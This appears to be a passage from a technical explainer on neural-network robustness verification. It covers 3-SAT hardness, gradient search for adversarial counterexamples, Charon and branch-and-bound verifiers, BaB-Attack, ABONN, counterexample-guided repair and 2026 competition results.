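The logic-formula benchmark illustrates why exact search is hard. Each problem starts from a 3-SAT formula, a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every condition hold. According to Ladner and colleagues, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 such formulas, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks.

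One way to encode a Boolean formula as a network is to make each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes the unit max(x₃ − x₁ − x₂, 0). When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, this unit is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. To check that each input is 0 or 1, the network also computes xᵢ − max(2xᵢ − 1, 0), which is zero only at those two values. V is the sum of the units for all the conditions, and B is the sum of the checks for all the variables. An input counts as a counterexample if V and B are both zero, and such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

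Amir and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as 3-SAT and a correct solution is quick to check. A fast search that always found existing counterexamples would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. If they are right, every fast search must miss counterexamples on some networks, whatever loss, step size or number of restarts it uses.

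This argument concerns the worst case, but many actual formulas are easy. Besides the two leaders, eight tools found at least 49 of the 50 satisfying inputs. SobolBox found 49 using a special mode for problems whose inputs are 0 or 1. Random 3-SAT formulas tend to be hardest at about 4.3 conditions per variable, and those with far fewer are usually easy to satisfy.

A gradient search can also fail on an easy formula because of the function it minimises. Suppose the formula requires each of 20 variables to be true, so that V is the sum of the terms 1 − xᵢ. If the search minimises V + B, each variable below 1/2 contributes 1 whatever its value, so its slope is zero. A random start then succeeds only if all 20 variables begin above 1/2, which happens about once in a million tries. If the search instead minimises the larger of V and B, which here is always V, every start leads to the solution.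 SuperSimple's 34 successes out of 50 may therefore reflect its choice of function or settings more than the difficulty of the formulas. It also gave 14 incorrect answers on this benchmark.

### Why one step is enough on random networks

At the other extreme, there are networks on which gradient search almost never fails. Consider a network with n inputs, k hidden units and one output, whose sign decides between two labels:

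f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0)

Each aᵢ is randomly 1 or −1, and each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1. The input x has length √n, as it would if its coordinates had a typical size of 1, so each hidden unit's input also has a typical size of 1. The random signs mostly cancel, so the output has a typical size of about 0.7. Its gradient has a length of about 0.7 too. Moving x a distance of about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output toward the opposite sign, is therefore usually enough to change the label. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, x has a length of about 55, so this changes it by less than 2%.

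The calculation works only if the gradient stays almost the same throughout the step. It does in large networks of this kind, because the step changes each hidden unit's input by only about 1/√n or 1/√k, whichever is larger, and few units switch on or off. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues made this argument rigorous in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). Their theorem covers networks with many more hidden units than inputs, as long as the number of hidden units does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Daniely and Shacham had previously proved that gradient descent succeeds when there are far fewer hidden units than inputs.

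Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to networks with a fixed number of layers. They attribute the counterexamples to such networks being almost linear near a typical input. The result requires some limit on depth, because a very deep random network can compute a nearly constant function, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly.

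These theorems are consistent with the hardness result because a 3-SAT encoding sets every weight deliberately, while the theorems hold for nearly all random weights. Neither result directly describes a trained network. Training moves the weights away from random values, and adversarial training specifically removes the counterexamples that a few gradient steps would reach.

### Which non-robust networks are easy to search

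Gradient search usually finds counterexamples easily if the network is nearly linear across the region and a change much smaller than ε can cause a misclassification. Many networks without adversarial training fit this description at the usual radii, which helps explain why even one-step attacks so often broke early networks. If the search finds no counterexample on such a network, that suggests a fault in the search.

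Gradient search has more difficulty finding counterexamples in networks trained to be robust at the radius under test, ε. Successful training removes the counterexamples that need only small changes to the input, so many of those that remain need a change close to ε. The hardest cases are networks trained against the search itself and networks whose weights encode a difficult combinatorial problem. Counterexamples can also be hard to find in small, ordinary networks when several conditions must fail at once.

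No single miss rate applies to all of these, but searching at slightly larger radii can help identify the doubtful cases. Suppose a search finds nothing at ε but finds a counterexample at 1.05ε. The smallest change that produces a counterexample may be just below ε, where PGD misses most often, or just above ε, in which case the property holds at ε. The original ε region should then get more restarts, including one from the new counterexample projected back into it, and should be among the first sent to an exact verifier.

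## Combining the search with a method that can prove robustness

Verifiers often combine gradient-based search with a proof method. If the search finds no counterexample, the property remains undecided, and a proof method alone can run for hours on a property that one gradient step would refute. The lowest margin the search finds is an upper bound on the smallest margin in the region, and the proof method gives a lower bound. A positive lower bound proves the property.

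### Bounding the margin over a whole region

Lower bounds usually come from sound over-approximation. The program passes a description of the whole input region through the network instead of a single input. At each layer, it computes a set that contains every value the layer can produce, and possibly some that it cannot. If the margin is positive everywhere in the final set, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may not produce the violating values for any input in the region.

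The simplest description gives each unit its own interval. A zonotope, which is a polytope symmetric about its centre, also keeps linear relations between units. The network with margin F(x) = 1 − 3·max(x − 1, 0) shows why these relations matter. For inputs from −1 to 0.5, h₁ is 0 and h₂ runs from 0 to 2, so the score of label 0 lies between 1 and 3 and that of label 1 between 2 and 4. Comparing the two intervals gives a lower bound of 2 − 3 = −1 on the margin, which is too low to prove robustness. But h₂ adds the same amount to both scores, so bounding their difference directly cancels it and gives a margin of exactly 1. Repeated halving would also prove the property with separate intervals, but only after cutting this region into three pieces.

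### Charon's algorithm

Charon, the 2019 verifier from Anderson and colleagues, alternates between search and proof. Given a region I and a target label K, it does the following:

1. Run PGD on the margin over I, and call the resulting point x*.
2. If F(x*) ≤ 0, return x* as a counterexample.
3. Choose an over-approximation, using x* and other information about the problem.
4. Try to prove the property on I with it. If this succeeds, return "verified".
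5. Otherwise cut I into two parts, I₁ and I₂, again using x*.
6. Run the whole procedure on I₁. If it returns a counterexample, return that.
7. Run the whole procedure on I₂ and return its result.

A counterexample in either part is also a counterexample for I, so the algorithm returns "verified" only after proving the property on both parts. Cutting the region helps the proof because over-approximation is usually tighter on smaller regions, and it also gives the search new starting points.

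The example on the region from −1 to 2 needs one cut. In the table, each search starts at the centre and takes plain gradient steps with α = 0.1, and the proof method bounds the score difference directly.

| Region | Start | Slope there | Search ends at | Lowest margin found | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | cut at 0.5 |
| −1 to 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 | proved |
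| 0.5 to 2 | 1.25 | −3 | 1.55 | −0.65 | not needed | counterexample |

The first search gets stuck at 0.5, where the slope is zero. The search on the left half also gets stuck, but the proof succeeds there. On the right half, the margin at 1.25 is 0.25, and a single step finds a counterexample. A random restart would have reached a counterexample with probability 1/3, as calculated earlier. Splitting the region also lets all further searches skip the left half, which has been proved robust.

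### What a failed search contributes

Charon uses four numbers to choose the over-approximation and the cut:

- the distance from the centre of the region to x*
- the margin at x*
- the size of the network's gradient at x*
- the average side length of the region

A small margin at x* suggests that the proof will need a more precise over-approximation, since even a small error could make the lower bound negative. Charon can choose whether to use intervals or zonotopes, and how many to combine. Anderson and colleagues give an example in which the proof fails with one zonotope because it includes a point where the two scores are equal. A union of two zonotopes excludes that point, so the proof succeeds.

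Charon cuts the region along either its longest dimension or the input coordinate that most influences the target score. It places the cut somewhere between the centre and x*. In the example, x* is the centre, so the cut has to be at 0.5.

A matrix of learned parameters turns the four numbers into these choices. Anderson and colleagues set the matrix using Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning parameters when each trial takes a lot of computation. They scored each trial by the time it took on 12 properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, counting 1,400 seconds for any property still unsolved after 700 seconds.

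It is unclear how much the learned choices help. ReluVal, a verifier with a fixed splitting strategy, solved only 35–70% as many of the properties that hold as Charon did. But the tools also used different over-approximations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, let alone the effect of the information from the failed search.

### Why the plain algorithm may never stop

If the region contains a counterexample, at least one part still contains one after every cut, and no sound method can prove the property on that part. The algorithm therefore stops only if a search finds a counterexample, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find one even on very small regions.

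The margin F(x) = |x − 1/3| on the region from 0 to 1 has only one counterexample, a tie at x = 1/3. If each search tests only the centre of its region and each cut halves the region, every centre is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so none equals 1/3. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm therefore keeps halving the part around 1/3 forever.

Anderson and colleagues fix this by changing step 2 to test whether F(x*) ≤ δ, for a small positive δ. With δ = 0.001, the algorithm stops after eight halvings in the example, when the centre is about 0.00065 from 1/3.

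The termination proof assumes that each cut reduces the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor λ < 1, and that the diameter of the over-approximated output set is at most a constant times that of the region. After enough cuts, the output set has a diameter below δ/2, so every score in it is within δ/2 of its value at x*. If F(x*) > δ, the target score's lead over any competing score shrinks by less than δ and stays positive throughout the set, so the robustness proof succeeds for that region. If F(x*) ≤ δ, the algorithm stops and returns x*.

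Keeping cuts away from the region's boundary isn't quite enough to satisfy the first assumption, although Anderson and colleagues suggest it is. Repeatedly halving a square along the same coordinate, for example, never brings its diameter below the length of the other side. Always halving the longest side does satisfy the assumption, but the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm eventually stops, which can take a very long time in high dimensions. Halving every side of a box with 784 free pixels once takes 784 levels of cuts and can produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

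Any point the modified algorithm returns is a δ-counterexample, meaning an input in the region for which the target label leads some competitor by at most δ. It may be a true counterexample, but it doesn't prove that one exists. In the first example, the smallest margin on the region from −1 to 1.3333 is 0.0001, so the property holds, but with δ = 0.001 the algorithm can still return 1.3333. A "verified" result is still a full proof, because the change affects only step 2.

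The effect of δ also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores by 1,000 turns a margin of 1 into 0.001, so with δ = 0.001 every input from −1 to 1 becomes a δ-counterexample, although the network's labels have not changed. A program should therefore report a counterexample only when F ≤ 0 and list positive margins below δ separately. Inputs with these small positive margins are also good starting points for another search.

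### What adding a search achieved in 2019

Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with about 100 properties for each network. Each property allowed pixels above a brightness threshold to brighten, up to white, and kept the other pixels fixed. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per property. On the 585 properties of fully connected networks, Charon found counterexamples for 123, Reluplex for one and ReluVal for none.

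Neither ReluVal nor Reluplex had a gradient search, so comparing Charon with them shows the value of adding one to a verifier. The comparison doesn't show how many counterexamples Charon's search missed, because some of the properties it left undecided may have been false. Overall, Charon solved 2.6 times as many properties as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

The 2026 competition shows a similar difference between finding counterexamples and proving robustness. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, came fairly close to the winner, α,β-CROWN, in the number of counterexamples found, but Ladner and colleagues credit it with only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982). This gap shows that difficult proofs need more than a single bound.

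### Searching inside branch and bound

Charon's splitting is a form of branch and bound, which divides a problem into subproblems, bounds each one and discards those that the bounds already settle. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes branch and bound as a general framework for verifiers, one that also works for networks that are not piecewise linear, such as those with sigmoid units, if there is a suitable way to compute bounds.

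For images, many verifiers split on a ReLU unit instead of splitting the input region. The unit is active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. In the example, splitting on h₁ is enough to decide robustness, because it gives the same two cases that the mixed-integer solver compared earlier. De Palma and colleagues prefer ReLU splitting for inputs with many coordinates.

The bounding step can also produce candidate counterexamples. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) uses a verifier that evaluates the real network at the input where the over-approximation reaches its lower bound. In the example, the straight-line bound from an earlier section shows that the margin is at least −x for x between −1 and 2. This bound is lowest at x = 2, where both the bound and the true margin are −2, so the verifier finds a counterexample before it splits anything,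 even though the gradient at the centre is zero. When the bound is loose, the candidate is often not a counterexample, but testing it takes only one evaluation.

A verifier can also run a gradient search at each subproblem. In De Palma and colleagues' pseudocode, this search covers the whole original region and ignores the constraints on the ReLU units. Any counterexample it finds is valid, but each search has to differ from the last to be useful. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses MI-FGSM, an iterated sign method that accumulates gradients from earlier steps, and varies the settings between runs.

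### Searching over activation patterns

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses branch and bound mainly to find counterexamples. Its method, BaB-Attack, searches over activation patterns, which record whether each ReLU unit is active. A complete pattern specifies one of the network's linear regions, and a linear program finds the margin's exact minimum in that region. Searching over patterns avoids the local minima that trap gradient descent, but there are usually far too many patterns to try.

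Verifiers usually split the subproblem with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. An attack has to go deep, because the complete patterns are at the bottom. BaB-Attack therefore splits several units at once, bounds all the resulting subproblems on a graphics processor and keeps a limited number of them. It discards those with a positive lower bound, since they contain no counterexample, and draws from the rest with probability proportional to exp(−0.1·L), where L is the lower bound. Given two subproblems with bounds of −20 and −10, it has a 73% chance of drawing the first one first and a 27% chance of drawing the second one first. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising subproblems, where many units are already fixed.

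BaB-Attack also uses failed gradient searches. It keeps the near-misses, which are the PGD results with the lowest positive margins, and records their activation patterns. It fixes units that have the same state in many of them, which leaves a smaller problem for the solver. A parallel search starts from the pattern of one near-miss, frees some of its units and looks for a counterexample among the neighbouring patterns. If the near-misses all lie in a part of the region without counterexamples, both techniques may miss the counterexamples elsewhere.

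Zhang and colleagues report that BaB-Attack was about ten times faster than giving the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, though slower than ordinary attacks. They designed it for cases that other methods leave open. In the slides for a talk on the method, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang describes the test cases as ones that no verifier could prove and that AutoAttack and PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps could not refute. Zhang also notes that α,β-CROWN now includes BaB-Attack. This could be one reason α,β-CROWN finds counterexamples that PGD misses, but the tool's description in the 2026 competition report does not mention the attack.

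### Choosing which subproblem to examine next

A verifier can also change the order of its subproblems without giving up completeness. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduce ABONN, which rates each undecided subproblem by how likely it seems to contain a counterexample:

rating = λ · (units already split / all units) + (1 − λ) · (lower bound / lowest bound)

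Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, set to 0.5 by default. Both bounds are negative, so a more negative bound gives a higher rating. A subproblem with more split units also rates higher, because its bound has less error and a negative value is more likely to reflect a real counterexample. In one example, the two halves of a problem have lower bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN searches the second half first and finds a counterexample after examining two fewer subproblems than a breadth-first search. To avoid relying too heavily on the ratings, it also gives some preference to branches it has explored less, following a rule from Monte Carlo tree search.

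The table shows how many problems each method solved within 1,000 seconds.

| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |

ABONN solved far more of the CIFAR-10 problems but had no advantage on MNIST. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative because the tests ran on eight CPU cores, and α,β-CROWN relies heavily on GPUs. The breadth-first method tests only the inputs that its bounds suggest, so the results don't show how much a better search order would help a verifier that runs PGD first.

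Searching the subproblems in a good order should mainly help when the property is false, since a proof has to cover all of them anyway. Fukuda and colleagues found this pattern on the smaller MNIST network. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was also faster on true properties, which they attribute to an interaction with the rule that chooses which unit to split.

Two of ABONN's developers, Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui, entered a verifier called ACT in the 2026 competition. Like ABONN's, ACT's search draws on Monte Carlo tree search. ACT finished tenth of 13, with 759 counterexamples and 799 proofs. It took part in only about half of the benchmarks, so this result is weak evidence about how well the search order works.

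### Ordering and excluding competing labels

Verifiers, like gradient searches, can treat each competing label as a separate problem. In *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call the competing labels "target labels". They first compute lower and upper bounds on every score over the region. They then drop any competitor whose upper bound is below the lower bound of the label the network should output, because it cannot win anywhere in the region. They give the remaining competitors to a verifier one at a time, starting with the highest upper bound, and stop at the first counterexample. If the verifier cannot decide at least one label and finds no counterexample for the others, the result is "unknown".

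Wan and colleagues added this method to three existing verifiers and report that it made them up to 36 times faster. They treat a high upper bound as a sign that misclassification is likely, but a high bound may just be loose. Checking the labels in a poor order wastes time but doesn't make the result wrong. When the property holds, the order makes little difference because the verifier has to settle every remaining label. The time saved in that case comes from the labels it can drop.

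Bounding the difference between each pair of scores directly can exclude more labels than bounding each score separately, as it does with label 0 in the example on the region from −1 to 0.5.

The same bounds can direct a gradient search. If a quick bound excludes 990 of 999 competing labels, a budget of 64 restarts allows seven for each of the remaining nine. A sound bound never excludes a label that could win, whereas trying only the highest-scoring labels can miss one.

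### Repairing the network

Counterexamples can also help correct a network. Counterexample-guided repair searches for a violation, adjusts the weights so that the network handles every counterexample found so far, and repeats until a verifier proves the property. The adjustment is also meant to preserve the network's performance on its ordinary task.

Fixing one counterexample can leave others nearby, so this process may not end. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) prove that it ends for linear models and single ReLU units if each round uses the worst counterexample, the one with the lowest value of the property. They leave the question open for neural networks on bounded regions. If each round may use any counterexample, repair can continue forever even for a linear model.

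Their example is the model θ − x, which must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1, with |θ| as small as possible. The answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier could return the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ never exceeds 1/2. Repairing the worst counterexample, x = 1, would give θ = 1 in one round.

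Repairing MNIST and aircraft-control networks usually took fewer rounds with the worst counterexamples than with the first ones the verifier found, but more time overall. Boetius and colleagues also tried PGD on an MNIST network, calling the verifier only when PGD found nothing more. This made repair much faster, because PGD was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. A gradient search that continues for a few steps after its first success is therefore useful in repair, although only the verifier can confirm that the repair is complete.

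### Dividing time between search and proof

A short search is worth running first even when few properties are false. Suppose the search takes one second and finds a counterexample for 80% of false properties, while an attempted proof takes 300 seconds. If 1% of properties are false, the search saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 300 = 2.4 seconds of proof time per property, which is more than the one second it takes.

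A longer search is harder to justify. Suppose it takes ten seconds, runs only after the short search fails, and raises the share of counterexamples found to 90%. If 1% of properties are false, it adds an average of 9.9 seconds per property and saves 0.3 seconds, whereas if 30% are false, it adds 7.6 seconds and saves 9.

Computing a quick bound between the two searches improves this balance. If the bound proves 95% of the true properties, the longer search has to run on only about 5% of all properties, and its average time in the 1% case falls from 9.9 seconds to about 0.5. The longer search still takes more time than the 0.3 seconds it saves, but a counterexample can be worth the extra time if the full proof would otherwise end without an answer. A sensible order is therefore a short search, a quick bound, a longer and more varied search, and then branch and bound with occasional searches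 inside it. With enough hardware, the search and branch and bound can also run in parallel, as they do in the competition tool Agate.

The two bounds on the smallest margin can help decide how to divide the remaining time between the search and the proof. If the lowest margin found is 0.01 and the lower bound is −5, both are worth improving. If they are 0.4 and −0.001, tightening the proof is the better use of the time, because the lower bound needs to rise only slightly to exceed zero.

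Results from Ladner and colleagues show how much the undecided share can vary. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on six networks trained to make proofs possible. The table covers the images that a network labelled correctly but the verifier did not prove robust. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Network and radius | Correct but not proved | Timed out | Share undecided |
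|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 17.50% | 6.58% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 25.09% | 14.33% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.70% | 1.34% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 23.14% | 1.32% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 13.40% | 2.36% | 18% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 13.54% | 4.01% | 30% |

The other unproved cases presumably have counterexamples. At a radius of 8/255, this leaves few cases for further search. On the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, more than half remain undecided, so a different kind of search, such as one over activation patterns, could resolve more cases there.

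Searching for counterexamples is wasted on subregions and competing labels that a sound bound has already excluded. It is probably also wasted on a long series of regions that barely differ from one already proved robust. De Palma and colleagues measured this while computing explanations for a network with about 230,000 ReLU units. Whenever the verifier timed out on a pixel, the standard procedure fixed that pixel again, so each new region was only slightly larger than a proved one. The runs averaged about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image, and found no counterexamples. When the researchers left the undecided pixels free to vary, the runs took less than a third as long and found an average of 207 counterexamples per MNIST image and 467 per CIFAR-10 image. But those counterexamples belong to larger regions, so they do not refute the original properties.

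Searching for counterexamples after a completed proof can still help test the verifier. ACT compares the network's outputs at sampled inputs with its computed bounds, since a single output outside those bounds reveals an error in the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, so a short search on a sample of "proved" regions is a reasonable precaution.
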